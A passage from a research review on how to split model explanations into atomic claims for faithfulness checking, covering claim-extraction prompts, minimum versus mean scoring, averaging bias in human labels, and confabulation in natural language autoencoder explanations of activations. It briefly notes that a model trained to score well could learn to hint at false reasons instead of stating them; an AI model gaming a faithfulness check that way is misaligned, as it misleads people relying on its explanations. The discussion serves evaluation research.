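The HallDetect prompt requires each claim to be extracted "exactly as it is written in the answer, even if it appears implausible". Oukelmoun and colleagues want to check what the model asserted, not a version that the splitter has corrected. If the refusal letter had given the applicant's *low* debts as a reason, a splitter that rewords freely might write "high debts", which makes more sense, removing the error before anyone could test it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspected that language models made similar corrections when writing explanations from reversed SHAP tables.

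Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues take the opposite approach and ask for claims "in your own words". They check whether a differently worded answer contains the same content, so neutral phrasing helps them. Neutral phrasing is riskier when an explanation's odd wording may itself be the error.

The HallDetect prompt asks for sentences that are copied exactly and also stand alone, and these requirements can conflict. "Her age played no part" is an exact copy, but it doesn't stand alone because "her" has no referent. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify pronouns separated from their referents as the main bottleneck in their system, since a checker can mistake them for contradictions. In their worked example, the splitter divides a three-sentence summary about a city council into its three sentences. The table also splits the loan explanation by sentence, which leaves the true reason and the false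 one in a single unit.

Copying smaller pieces wouldn't help, since no unbroken string of words in the explanation contains only the claim that the model rejected the application because of her high debts. To isolate that claim, the splitter has to repeat "I rejected the application because" before "her debts are high". A workable rule for explanations would let the splitter repeat and rearrange words and replace pronouns, but not change what the sentence asserts.

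Removing hedges breaks that rule. Chen and colleagues tell their splitter to leave out phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so "I feel that maybe the transport cost is too high" becomes "The transport cost is too high". They accept the loss because definite statements are easier to compare, and they record who made each claim. In a model's explanation, the same edit would turn "I thought her income was too low" into "Her income was too low", which is a claim about the applicant rather than the model. It would also make "her income may have contributed" a definite claim, which a test could refute more firmly than the original wording justifies.

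### How many claims the list may hold

HallDetect allows at most $\min(10,\, 4 \times \text{sentences})$ claims, so the loan explanation could produce up to eight, and any text of three or more sentences up to ten. The prompt gives no rule for choosing among more than ten, so the splitter could leave out a false reason in a long explanation just because the list was full. CIG allows 30, and its prompt includes an instruction to keep the most important claims.

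Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues instead set a target of 8 to 15 claims, with fewer for shallow answers and up to 20 for rich ones. GPT-4o returned between 11 and 20 for each answer. The researchers made 3,355 checks on 192 pairs of answers, or about 17.5 claims per pair, so the typical list exceeded the target. They found that 49.8% of the original claims remained when the model had to follow a restriction.

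For a two-sentence explanation, by contrast, a splitter that ignores the allowance for shallow text has to pad its list to reach eight claims, and it can always find more. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags, from which a splitter could extract "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their evaluation partly because splitting has no clear end point.

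Padding lowers the mean, and it can also weaken a rule that is meant to be strict. For each claim, HallDetect takes the strongest support found anywhere in the source and subtracts the strongest contradiction, giving a score $s_i$. The score for the whole text is

$$1 - \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)^{1/n},$$

or 1 if any $s_i$ is zero or less. The system flags a text at 0.5 or above. One contradicted claim is therefore enough to flag a text, much as under the minimum rule. A weakly supported claim is different. With invented scores of 0.1 for a doubtful reason and 0.9 for one other claim, the text scores 0.70 and the system flags it. If the splitter adds six input facts that also score 0.9, the text scores 0.32 and passes.

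On one set of human-labelled news summaries, HallDetect caught 96 to 100% of the summaries with errors, depending on which language model did the splitting, but 36 to 42% of the summaries it flagged had no errors. When the same checker judged each summary whole, it caught only 52%, and 17% of the summaries it flagged had no errors. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the summaries, because HallDetect also divides the source into passages. It also doesn't test whether the system flagged the right claim, because the labels cover whole summaries.

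### Leaving out sentences with no clear reading

Unlike most splitters, Claimify checks for ambiguity. After removing anything that nobody could verify, it looks for words with unclear referents and for grammar that allows more than one reading. It discards the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear, unless a group of readers given the context would probably agree on the meaning. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran it with three language models, it discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason.

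The splitter could discard the loan explanation's first sentence. "Because the applicant's income is low and her debts are high" may mean that each reason counted by itself or that only the combination did. If the splitter labels that ambiguity unresolvable, it discards the sentence, which contains the explanation's only false reason. Discarding unclear sentences makes sense in fact-checking, where a wrong guess can lead to a false accusation. For an explanation, it would be better to report the discarded sentences alongside the score, because someone refused a loan needs to know that the stated reason is unclear.

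Even deciding whether a sentence contains something to check takes practice. Three annotators judged this for 6,490 sentences from chatbot answers. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. Claims about a model's reasons may be even harder to judge, because they seem unverifiable to anyone who thinks verification means searching the web.

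Metropolitansky and Larson report that Claimify outperformed existing methods under their own evaluation framework. One test in that framework would expose the missing "because" in the FARCA list. It compares the verdict on a claim with the verdict on a version that includes as much of the claim's context as possible. If the verdicts differ, the missing context is a problem. "The applicant's income is low" passes, but it fails once "and this contributed to the rejection" is added, so the splitter cut too much. The test was built for claims checked against documents, but it should work equally well with interventions because it only compares verdicts.

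### Claims that need inference

Oomen and colleagues keep their subclaims close to whole clauses because very small units can lose meaning. HalluTree then sorts the subclaims, leaving out opinions and other unverifiable statements. "Extractive" subclaims can be checked directly against the source, while "inferential" ones require reasoning from it. Small checkers handle the extractive subclaims. For the inferential ones, a language model lists supporting facts and writes out the steps from those facts to a verdict. A summary passes only if every remaining subclaim passes.

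Across five sets of summaries and Wikipedia claims, HalluTree averaged 74.6% balanced accuracy. Treating every subclaim as extractive reduced this to 67.2%, and treating every one as inferential reduced it to 72.6%. Sorting the subclaims into these two types therefore helped, although a specialised checker that gives no reasons for its verdicts scored slightly higher, at 76.1%.

A claim can be inferential, meaning that it takes reasoning to check, even when the explanation states it outright. "Her low income contributed to the rejection" appears in the loan explanation in almost those words. A labeller with a table of each input's influence on the decision could look up whether it is true. A labeller with only the application form would have to reason, and HalluTree's method is risky in that case because its supporting facts may include common knowledge that nobody verifies. A language model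 could argue that low income makes repayment harder, that this applicant's income is low, and that her income therefore counted against her. Each premise is sensible, but the conclusion is false of the loan model, so the label would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Xie and colleagues use a test that could catch this. They remove the sentence of evidence most relevant to a claim and run the checker again. If the verdict barely changes, they give it less weight, since the checker was probably relying on something other than the evidence. In a pilot with three checkers, verdicts that depended more on the evidence were more often right. In the loan example, the test would delete the income row from the table of influences. A checker that still accepted the claim about income would be relying on what banks usually do.

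### Whether to extract implied claims

Chen and colleagues ask for explicit claims and also for "salient implicit claims a listener would confidently infer". In the table, the second request adds the claim that nothing besides income and debts contributed, which is true of the debts-only model.

The CIG list in the table includes the causal claims, but this is a generous reading of the prompt, which doesn't guarantee that they will be extracted. In the prompt's example, a speaker lists several dangers of owning a gun and concludes that it is too risky. The extracted claims cover each danger and the conclusion, but leave out that the dangers are the speaker's reason for the conclusion. A splitter that copied this pattern would miss the false reason in the loan explanation but still add an implied claim.

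The main argument for extracting implied claims is that people act on what they take an explanation to mean. The remedial-class letter that only hinted at the student's health as a reason contained no false sentence about the model, so a splitter limited to stated claims would extract nothing false from it. If only stated claims counted, a model trained to score well could also learn to hint at false reasons instead of stating them.

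However, the splitter may invent false claims that then count against the explanation. Banks often compare debts with income, so a language model splitting the loan explanation might add the claim "the model compared her debts with her income". The explanation contains no such comparison, and the claim is false if the loan model uses only debts. Adding it to the CIG list would raise the unfaithful count from 1 of 7 to 2 of 8. The splitter's guesses come from the same general knowledge that makes false explanations plausible, so a reviewer may also find them reasonable. FARCA's rule that every claim must match words in the text would prevent this, but it would also exclude every claim that the explanation does imply.

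The published results don't show how often the splitter infers a claim incorrectly. Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings of how much a contribution advanced the discussion correlated at 0.71 with its number of claims and at 0.70 with its number of tokens. Neither correlation measures whether listeners would infer the implied claims. Chen and colleagues also warn that extraction errors carry through to later analyses.

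Implied claims in an explanation are worth extracting if they are kept separate from the stated ones. Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets because it is less reliable, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Whole claims could be marked the same way. The result for the CIG list would then be 1 of 6 stated claims unfaithful and 0 of 1 implied claims unfaithful. An invented claim would affect only the second figure, which readers would know to treat with more caution.

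Another safeguard is to list possible implications before reading the explanation. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues work from an existing list of claims when they check whether an answer still conveys each one, and they count a claim as conveyed if the answer states or clearly implies it. For loan decisions, a bank could prepare claims such as "no other factor contributed" and ask several readers whether each explanation implies them. The splitter couldn't invent new claims, but the bank would miss any implication it hadn't thought of.

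## Whole sentences against their subclaims in human-labelled summaries

The comparison of prompts used labels from an imagined perfect test. Real labels come from people or models, and people often give a single verdict on a whole sentence or text. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) investigated whether people who call a text faithful have checked every part of it. Their labels record whether a document supports what its summary says, and nobody in the study judged a model's reasons. The results still bear on explanations, because someone who labels "I rejected the application because the applicant's income is low and her debts are high" also has to notice when only half of the sentence is right.

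### Two rules for turning many labels into one

A text counts as unfaithful under the minimum rule if even one unit lacks support, but under the mean rule a text with one unsupported unit out of five still scores 0.8.

*UniSumEval* (2024), a collection of labelled summaries, scores each summary by the proportion of its sentences that are factually correct. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) calls a summary consistent only if every sentence in it is consistent. The choice of measure greatly changes the reported error rate. When five models summarised the main topics of broadcast interviews for *TofuEval*, an average of 17.5% of the sentences contained an error, but 37.2% of the summaries contained at least one.

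In many other collections, labellers gave each summary one overall label, and researchers assume the labellers applied the minimum rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou suspected that the labellers didn't. Checking every sentence against a long document is tiring, so a labeller may form a general impression and accept a summary that is mostly right. They call this averaging bias.

### Inferring the rule from correlations

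To test the idea, they had five open-weight language models judge each summary sentence by sentence. They combined each judge's labels by the minimum rule and by the mean rule, then measured how strongly each resulting score correlated with the human label (1 is a perfect correlation, 0 is none).

If the judge and the human labeller were both perfect and the human applied the minimum rule, the minimum score would always equal the human label, so its correlation with the label would be 1 and the mean's would be lower. So if the mean correlates at least as well as the minimum, the human probably wasn't applying the minimum rule.

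This inference requires an accurate judge. In a text of $M$ units, a single false flag moves the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean by only $1/M$, so a careless judge damages the minimum score first. The mean could then win even though the humans were perfectly strict. How much carelessness the test can survive depends on how far ahead the minimum starts. If each unit has an independent probability $p$ of being supported, the correlation between the mean and a strict human's label, with a perfect judge, is

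$$\sqrt{\frac{M p^{M-1}}{1+p+\dots+p^{M-1}}}.$$

With five units and $p = 0.96$, this is already 0.96, so the minimum leads by only 0.04. Zhang, Feng and Zhou prove that the minimum keeps its lead as long as the judge's error rate is below a threshold that depends on $M$ and $p$, and the inference is valid only below that threshold.

### Results for whole summaries

The mean did better for all five judges on two of the four benchmarks, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. The researchers also reviewed 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries people had called faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Some of the 61 were leftover website text, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news".

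Those 61 sentences show that summaries labelled faithful can contain real errors. The correlations are weaker evidence of how people judge summaries than they look, because HaluEval supplies 20,000 of the roughly 22,000 summaries and nobody labelled them. Half are reference summaries assumed to be faithful, and the other half are summaries that ChatGPT wrote with deliberate errors. Some references end with a stray link or an advertisement for another article. If a judge flags that stray sentence, the summary's score will disagree with its "faithful" label under the minimum rule but mostly agree with it under the mean rule. The mean rule can therefore match the labels better even though no person produced them by averaging.

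AggreFact-Other has human labels, but its texts don't split cleanly into sentences. When the researchers labelled a sample of sentences by hand to estimate the judges' error rates, 54% of those from AggreFact-Other were fragments or otherwise unclear, leaving 28 usable sentences. The judges' estimated error rates there ranged from 14% to 29%, below the threshold of 32%, but with so few sentences, the 95% confidence intervals for three of the five judges extend above it. On AggreFact-CNN, all five intervals extend above the threshold of 17.5%.

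The study didn't need to rely on models alone for DiverSumm, because people had already labelled 3,138 of its 4,686 sentences, according to *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark. For two of the benchmark's five sources, the summary label is calculated from people's verdicts on each sentence rather than from their overall impression of the summary.

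Even if taking the minimum subclaim score beat averaging the scores, labellers could still have produced some of their labels by averaging. In a simulation based on DiverSumm with a perfect judge, the two rules tied when 40% of the labels came from averaging.

### The same test inside the sentence

Zhang, Feng and Zhou also took sentences that people had labelled individually and asked whether each label reflected every claim in its sentence. This part of the study is more relevant to how to split an explanation.

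They used two collections. The first was *TofuEval*, in which professional linguists had labelled summaries of interviews and city council meetings. The study gives its size as 4,903 sentences, although Tang and colleagues, who built it, count 3,966. The second was MSumBench, which contributed 5,367 sentences. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) built it from sources including news, medical papers and meetings, and describe it in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*.

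Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, split the sentences with FActScore's prompt. It wasn't given the source documents, so it couldn't use them to correct a claim while extracting it. The TofuEval sentences became 23,121 subclaims, an average of 4.72 per sentence, and the MSumBench sentences became 26,979, an average of 5.03. In both collections, 99.4% of the sentences contained at least two subclaims. The researchers left out the rest, since the two rules always agree when there is only one claim. The same five judges then checked every subclaim against the source.

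| Judge | Mean rule, TofuEval | Minimum rule, TofuEval | Mean rule, MSumBench | Minimum rule, MSumBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The numbers are correlations with the human sentence label, rounded to two decimals. The mean had the higher correlation in all ten comparisons, by 0.105 to 0.160 on TofuEval and by 0.029 to 0.099 on MSumBench.

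Zhang, Feng and Zhou acknowledge that mistakes by the splitter or the judges could have produced part of this pattern. To check, they looked at sentences that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one subclaim. These made up 13.9% of the human-faithful sentences in TofuEval and 9.8% of those in MSumBench. They reviewed ten from each collection and counted an error as confirmed only if the sentence made the flagged claim and the source did not support it. They confirmed errors in 4 of the 10 TofuEval sentences and 5 of the 10 from MSumBench.

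One confirmed *TofuEval* sentence refers to Resolution 20-0386 instead of Resolution 21-0386, but the source supports everything else in it. In another, the United States may pursue military action "regardless of the outcome" of certain meetings. According to the source, there would first be one more attempt to restore inspections, so the sentence reverses a condition. Almost any splitter would isolate the wrong resolution number. The second error is in the connection between two events, so a list containing only "the United States may pursue military action" and "there are meetings" would omit it.

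### How many flags a careful judge would raise by mistake

If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported subclaims, independently, a fully supported sentence with 4.72 subclaims has a probability of $0.95^{4.72} \approx 0.79$ of receiving no flags. Under the minimum rule, the judge would therefore call about 21% of such sentences unfaithful. With 20 claims, which some of the published prompts allow, the figure is 64%. The mean rule is much less sensitive to the number of claims, because the expected score is 0.95 regardless.

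Tang and colleagues measured this build-up on a smaller scale, using sentences as units. For summaries of the less central topics in interviews, a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrongly flagged 5.7% of the correct sentences. When they combined its sentence labels by the minimum rule, it wrongly flagged 12.5% of the correct summaries, even though the summaries in *TofuEval* average fewer than three sentences.

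The error threshold was meant to rule out this explanation, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou report judge error rates and thresholds only for whole sentences. The linguists accepted about 81% of the *TofuEval* sentences, going by the error rates that Tang and colleagues published. With that share and 4.72 subclaims per sentence, Zhang, Feng and Zhou's formula gives a rough threshold of about 4% for subclaims.

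The lowest sentence-level error rate for any judge on any benchmark was 10%. Subclaims may be easier to judge, but we can't assume this, because *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* builds on earlier findings that splitting doesn't consistently help checkers. Unless the judges were much more accurate on subclaims than on sentences, the condition for the test wasn't met, and ten wins out of ten don't establish that people averaged.

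The gaps may be too large for strict labels and a noisy judge alone to explain. If the judge errs equally often in both directions and each subclaim is true or false independently of the others, as the threshold formula assumes, these two factors could put the mean ahead by at most about 0.05 on sentences like those in *TofuEval*. The observed gaps there are at least twice that.

The second assumption is doubtful, though, because in FActScore's nested lists one wrong detail can make several claims fail together. In an invented case, 81% of sentences are fully supported, every sentence has five subclaims, and the judge mislabels 5% of subclaims. If subclaims fail independently, a strict human's labels correlate at 0.60 with the minimum and 0.61 with the mean. If instead each faulty sentence has exactly two false subclaims, the correlations are 0.63 and 0.82. The mean's lead is then larger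 than in any of the ten real comparisons, even though the human didn't average. The mean does better because it scores a sentence with two detected failures lower than one with a single subclaim wrongly flagged, while the minimum scores them the same.

### Averaging, overlooking and different standards

Even a valid result would show only that the labellers weren't perfectly strict. They might have noticed a wrong detail and decided it didn't matter, or they might have missed it. Someone who tries to apply the minimum rule but spots each false subclaim only 60% of the time will accept 40% of sentences with one error and about 6% of sentences with three. Their labels would look like those of someone who averages over the subclaims.

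One of the confirmed errors is better explained by the labeller overlooking unsupported subclaims than by averaging across all the subclaims. The sentence, from MSumBench, mentions mass spectrometry, neuropeptides and three organs, none of which appears in the source. The reviewers judged most of the sentence unsupported, so a labeller who averaged should have rejected it.

The labelling in both collections could also have missed errors. In *TofuEval*, two linguists who labelled the same sentences reached only fair to moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.42 on interviews and 0.34 on council meetings). Tang and colleagues found that the linguists often marked sentences as inconsistent for bad reasons, such as the summary being incomplete, and reviewed the written explanations to remove these false alarms. But the linguists explained only the sentences they rejected, so this review couldn't find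 errors in sentences they had accepted.

For MSumBench, three crowd workers labelled each sentence after reading one language model's defence of it, another's attack on it, and a tentative verdict from a third. The arguments discuss which parts of the sentence match the source, which gave the workers some help in checking those parts. Their agreement was still modest (an alpha of 0.55 for English). The final labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% when checked against two experts. Ordinary labelling mistakes at that rate could account for a fair number of the errors in accepted sentences.

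Some disagreements may come from different standards rather than mistakes. The linguists accepted whatever the document stated or implied, and their guidelines allowed everyday common knowledge. Under their published prompt, which was written for sentences, the judges should label a sentence as not faithful "when in doubt". In one of the nine confirmed errors, a sentence calls a disease rare, but the source establishes only that it is an autosomal recessive disorder. A strict checker has to reject "rare", but a labeller who thinks the source implies it may accept the sentence even after reading every word. Labellers of explanations would differ in the same way if one accepted "her high debts decided the outcome" as a fair paraphrase of "her high debts contributed" and another did not.

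### Real errors and false alarms among the flags

The manual review is better evidence than the correlations because it shows specific errors in individual sentences. If its results held for all the flagged sentences, out of every 100 *TofuEval* sentences that people accepted, all five judges would flag about 14. About 6 of those would contain a real error that the whole-sentence label had hidden, and about 8 would be false alarms. For MSumBench, the figures would be about 5 of each.

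These estimates are rough because they are based on only ten cases per collection. The share of accepted sentences with a confirmed error could be from about 2% to 10% in TofuEval and from 2% to 8% in MSumBench. The estimates also leave out errors that at least one judge missed. The reviewers could see which subclaim the judges had flagged, which may have made them more likely to agree.

If the five judges each wrongly flagged a fifth of the good sentences independently, all five would wrongly flag fewer than one good sentence in 2,000. The review suggests that they all wrongly flagged about one in 12 in *TofuEval*. The judges must have made many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five separate checks would be. Three of the judges come from the Qwen3 family, and all five received the same list of subclaims.

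That shared list matters because even a perfect judge would flag a claim that the splitter had invented or distorted. Zhang, Feng and Zhou don't report how many of the 11 unconfirmed cases came from the splitter and how many from the judges. Wanner and colleagues found that about 3% of their own splitter's claims were stray. Even at that low rate, a sentence with 4.72 subclaims would have about a one in eight chance of containing a stray claim. Some stray claims would happen to be true, but under the minimum rule a single false one would make the whole sentence count as unfaithful.

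Labelling a whole sentence "false" also hides how much of the sentence is false. For *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, three doctoral students labelled the parts of 399 compound rumours from Twitter. Under the existing labels, 20.3% of the rumours (about 81) were false, but the students labelled only 8.3% of the 1,169 subclaims (about 97) false. A typical false rumour therefore probably had just one false part, like the first sentence of the loan explanation.

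Compound sentences in explanations are worth splitting before people label them, but people should recheck a flagged subclaim before labelling it unfaithful. They should first check that the original sentence makes the flagged claim, which catches the splitter's mistakes. If it does, the claim is worth testing again, preferably with a different kind of evidence, since similar judges tend to repeat each other's errors. These checks wouldn't help with reasons that count only together, because the splitter would already have separated them.

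Labellers should also see the list of claims next to the original sentence and label each claim separately. That would reduce both averaging and overlooking, so we don't need to know which one misled the people who labelled the summaries. Any overall score can be calculated from the labels afterwards. If the score uses the minimum rule, the number of claims should appear beside it, because a faithful explanation with 20 claims is about three times as likely to fail as one with five at the same rate of false flags.

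## Checking claims in activation explanations against the source text

Researchers have no record of what an activation contains, so they usually check NLA explanations against the text the model had read when it produced the activation. This test of source support can catch an invented quotation, but it can't settle whether the explanation is faithful, because the activation may contain information that isn't in the text.

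### How an NLA learns to describe an activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with three copies of one language model. The target stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The other two become the verbalizer, which writes the explanation, and the reconstructor, which reconstructs the activations from that explanation alone.

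1. The target processes ordinary text. The researchers record its activation at one word position, in a middle-to-late layer, and rescale it to length 1.
2. A verbalizer that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense, so it needs a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 gets each text up to the recorded position and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need for predicting the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists.
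3. The verbalizer then writes several explanations of each new activation. The reconstructor turns each one into an estimate, and the explanations with the closest estimates earn the highest reward. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier writing.
4. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations, so it adapts to whatever the verbalizer writes.

For an activation $h$ and an explanation $z$, the reward is $-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$, where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained,

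$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why the explanations contain false statements

The reward measures only the distance between the original activation and its reconstruction, so it doesn't penalize the verbalizer for inventing a name if the reconstructor can still recover the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The source text introduces Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the last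 two look rather like "Grizzell", so a wrong name may still give the reconstructor information about the right one.

The warm start probably contributes too. Claude has the text and can quote from it, and the verbalizer learns to write in the same style, including the quotations, even though it works from an activation that may not determine the exact words.

In a July 2026 report that Lek and colleagues cite, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how well an NLA can reconstruct activations when its explanations are false. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. For one NLA, they asked Claude to write warm-start descriptions that were related to the text but false. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with an ordinary warm start, although a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims true. Claude's false descriptions still quoted the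 last word of each text correctly, and Zhang and Turner suspect that such fragments of truth may be enough for a decent reconstruction.

Training removes some kinds of falsehood. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 rounds. A sentence that never changes can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it uses up space. The false claims that remain are therefore more likely to help the reconstructor. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that reconstruction barely distinguishes a true account from one with a single falsified claim.

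### Themes, entities and details

To find out which kinds of claims are wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. They had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the verifiable claims from each explanation, judge whether each was valid, and rate how specific it was. A theme claim might be that the content concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. An entity claim names someone or something, such as a historical figure called Jungjong. A detail claim is more specific still, such as an alleged quotation.

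Zhang and Turner report that the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about specific details. Most false claims were at least loosely related to the text. Claims that also appeared in the explanations of the preceding words were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading NLA explanations for their themes and repeated claims, and they are suspicious of single specific claims. They also note that Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

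The categories depend on how the explanation is split. "The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong" is one entity claim, and it is false if the text never names him. FActScore's prompt would tend to split it into three nested claims: the text mentions a historical figure, the figure is Korean, and his name is Jungjong. If the text mentions a different Korean official, the first two claims are true and the third is false.

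The overall rate depends on the mix of claims as well. Take the three rates above and suppose that an explanation makes two theme claims, one entity claim and one detail claim. The expected share of supported claims is

$$\frac{2(0.64) + 0.28 + 0.24}{4} = 45\%.$$

With two themes, three entities and five details, the figure is 33%. The explanation looks noticeably worse, even though each type of claim is as reliable as before.

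This makes it hard to tell how training affects the truth of the explanations, and the studies disagree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's recipe on three open models and found that unsupported content grew by up to 11 percentage points. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that all its evaluations improved early in training, which should include the share of accurate claims.

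The studies used different models, different warm-start data and different judges, so any of these could explain the disagreement. The splitting could too. Zhang and Turner gave Claude Opus 4.8 a text and an explanation and asked it to make roughly "1–2 claims per sentence". It then had to score each claim from 0 for fully false to 1 for fully true, give partial credit leniently, and skip anything it couldn't determine. (They call a claim "plausible" if it is objectively true of the text, which is source support rather than plausibility as defined earlier.)

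They prompt Opus to return only comma-separated scores, so the claims themselves are not recorded. If Opus found more names to check in the later explanations, or split the later sentences into smaller claims, the average could fall without any type of claim becoming less reliable. I doubt this explains a drop as large as 21% to 7.6%, but we can't rule it out from the scores alone.

### One mixed sentence or five claims

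Suppose a model has read a passage about how Korean court officials kept royal records. The passage names no people, places or dates, but the NLA explains the activation like this:

> A formal history of how Korean court officials kept the dynasty's royal records, mentioning Sejong, Busan, 1592 and Admiral Yi.

The theme is right and the four details are invented.

| Unit | What the labeller judges | False | Share |
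|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The sentence as written | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Clause | The theme; the list of things mentioned | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Claim | The theme; Sejong; Busan; 1592; Admiral Yi | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Finer claim | It is a history; it is formal; it concerns Korea; it concerns court officials; it concerns royal records; the four details | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Word | All 20 words | 5 of 20 | 25% |

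Splitting the explanation into claims instead of clauses raises the false share from 50% to 80%, because the list of details becomes four claims while the theme stays whole. Splitters tend to cut this way because a checker can look up each name or number separately, while a theme reads like one idea even when it takes 13 words to express. A theme then counts as much as a single date, so the score for an explanation with many details mostly reflects those details.

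The idea of an atomic claim does not require this. The theme also contains several assertions. When the splitter separates them (fourth row), the false share drops to 44%, although the labeller has no new information about the explanation.

The five-claim list is still the most useful one for a reader because it shows which claims to disbelieve. The problem is turning it into one percentage. Separate counts for each level, here 1 of 1 themes and 0 of 4 details supported, mostly avoid this. If the verbalizer had invented eight details instead of four, the theme count would be the same and the detail count would be 0 of 8.

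### Counting by claim and by token

Lek and colleagues gave a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the source text and the explanation. The model split the explanation into atomic claims and labelled each one "supported" if the source states or entails it, "contradicted" if the source is incompatible with it, and "unsupported" otherwise. It had to quote evidence from the source for the first two labels. It marked predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation as "not assessed". Lek and colleagues report two measures of these verdicts.

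Assertion risk is the share of assessed claims that are unsupported or contradicted. Confabulated token coverage is the share of the explanation's tokens (words and word fragments) that those claims occupy.

| NLA | Share of claims | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rerun | 83.7% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, rerun | 77.8% | 44.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, rerun | 81.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, released by Anthropic | 76.3% | 55.4% |

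For the Gemma-3-12B rerun, more than three-quarters of the claims fail, but they take up less than half of the text. One possible reason is that the failed claims are shorter. If every token belonged to exactly one assessed claim, the supported claims would need to be about 4.4 times as long as the failed ones on average. That is plausible, since the theme in the Korean example has 13 words and the invented details have one or two each.

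Overlap between claims also widens the gap, because coverage counts each token once, however many failed claims share it. If the splitter turns "Admiral Yi" into one claim that the text mentions an admiral and another that his name is Yi, the number of failed claims goes up while the number of tokens stays the same.

NLA explanations also contain many words about what might come next, partly because the warm-start prompt includes an instruction to predict this. The judge doesn't assess these predictions, but they seem to count towards the explanation's length, which would lower the share of tokens in failed claims without changing the share of claims that fail. For example, a 100-token explanation could have nine assessed claims, of which seven fail and take up 44 tokens. The two supported claims might take up 26 tokens, and predictions and connecting words the other 30. Then 78% of the claims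 would fail, and they would take up 44% of the tokens, almost exactly the Gemma figures. The other 56% of the text shouldn't be assumed reliable, since fewer than half of its tokens would belong to supported claims.

The choice of measure also affects which NLA looks best. Among the three reruns, Gemma has the lowest share of failed claims, but Apertus has the lowest share of failed tokens. The released Gemma-3-27B NLA does slightly better than the Gemma-3-12B rerun by claim and 11 points worse by token. Which measure to use depends on the purpose. The share of failed claims is closer to the chance that a claim picked from the list is wrong, and the share of failed tokens is closer to the share of reading time spent on unsupported material. Neither measure shows whether an explanation got the theme wrong or only a date.

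The minimum rule doesn't help at these error rates, because nearly every explanation contains at least one failed claim and would therefore score 0.

One advantage of counting by token is that the splitter affects the result less, because cutting a false phrase into more pieces doesn't lengthen the phrase. But the splitter still determines where a claim begins and ends. If it treats the whole Korean sentence as one unsupported claim, coverage goes from 25% to 100%.

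### Fewer false claims, or vaguer ones

Bazzani and Mossing separate claims by what they are about before grading them. They had an NLA for Qwen3-8B explain one randomly chosen position in each of 1,000 documents, a mix of web pages and chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 then split each explanation into claims about the text, claims about how the text will continue, and claims that nobody could check. Claim accuracy is the share of correct claims among the text claims that Opus graded as correct or incorrect. Predictions therefore can't affect the score, as they might if a splitter turned "expects a date" into "the text contains a date".

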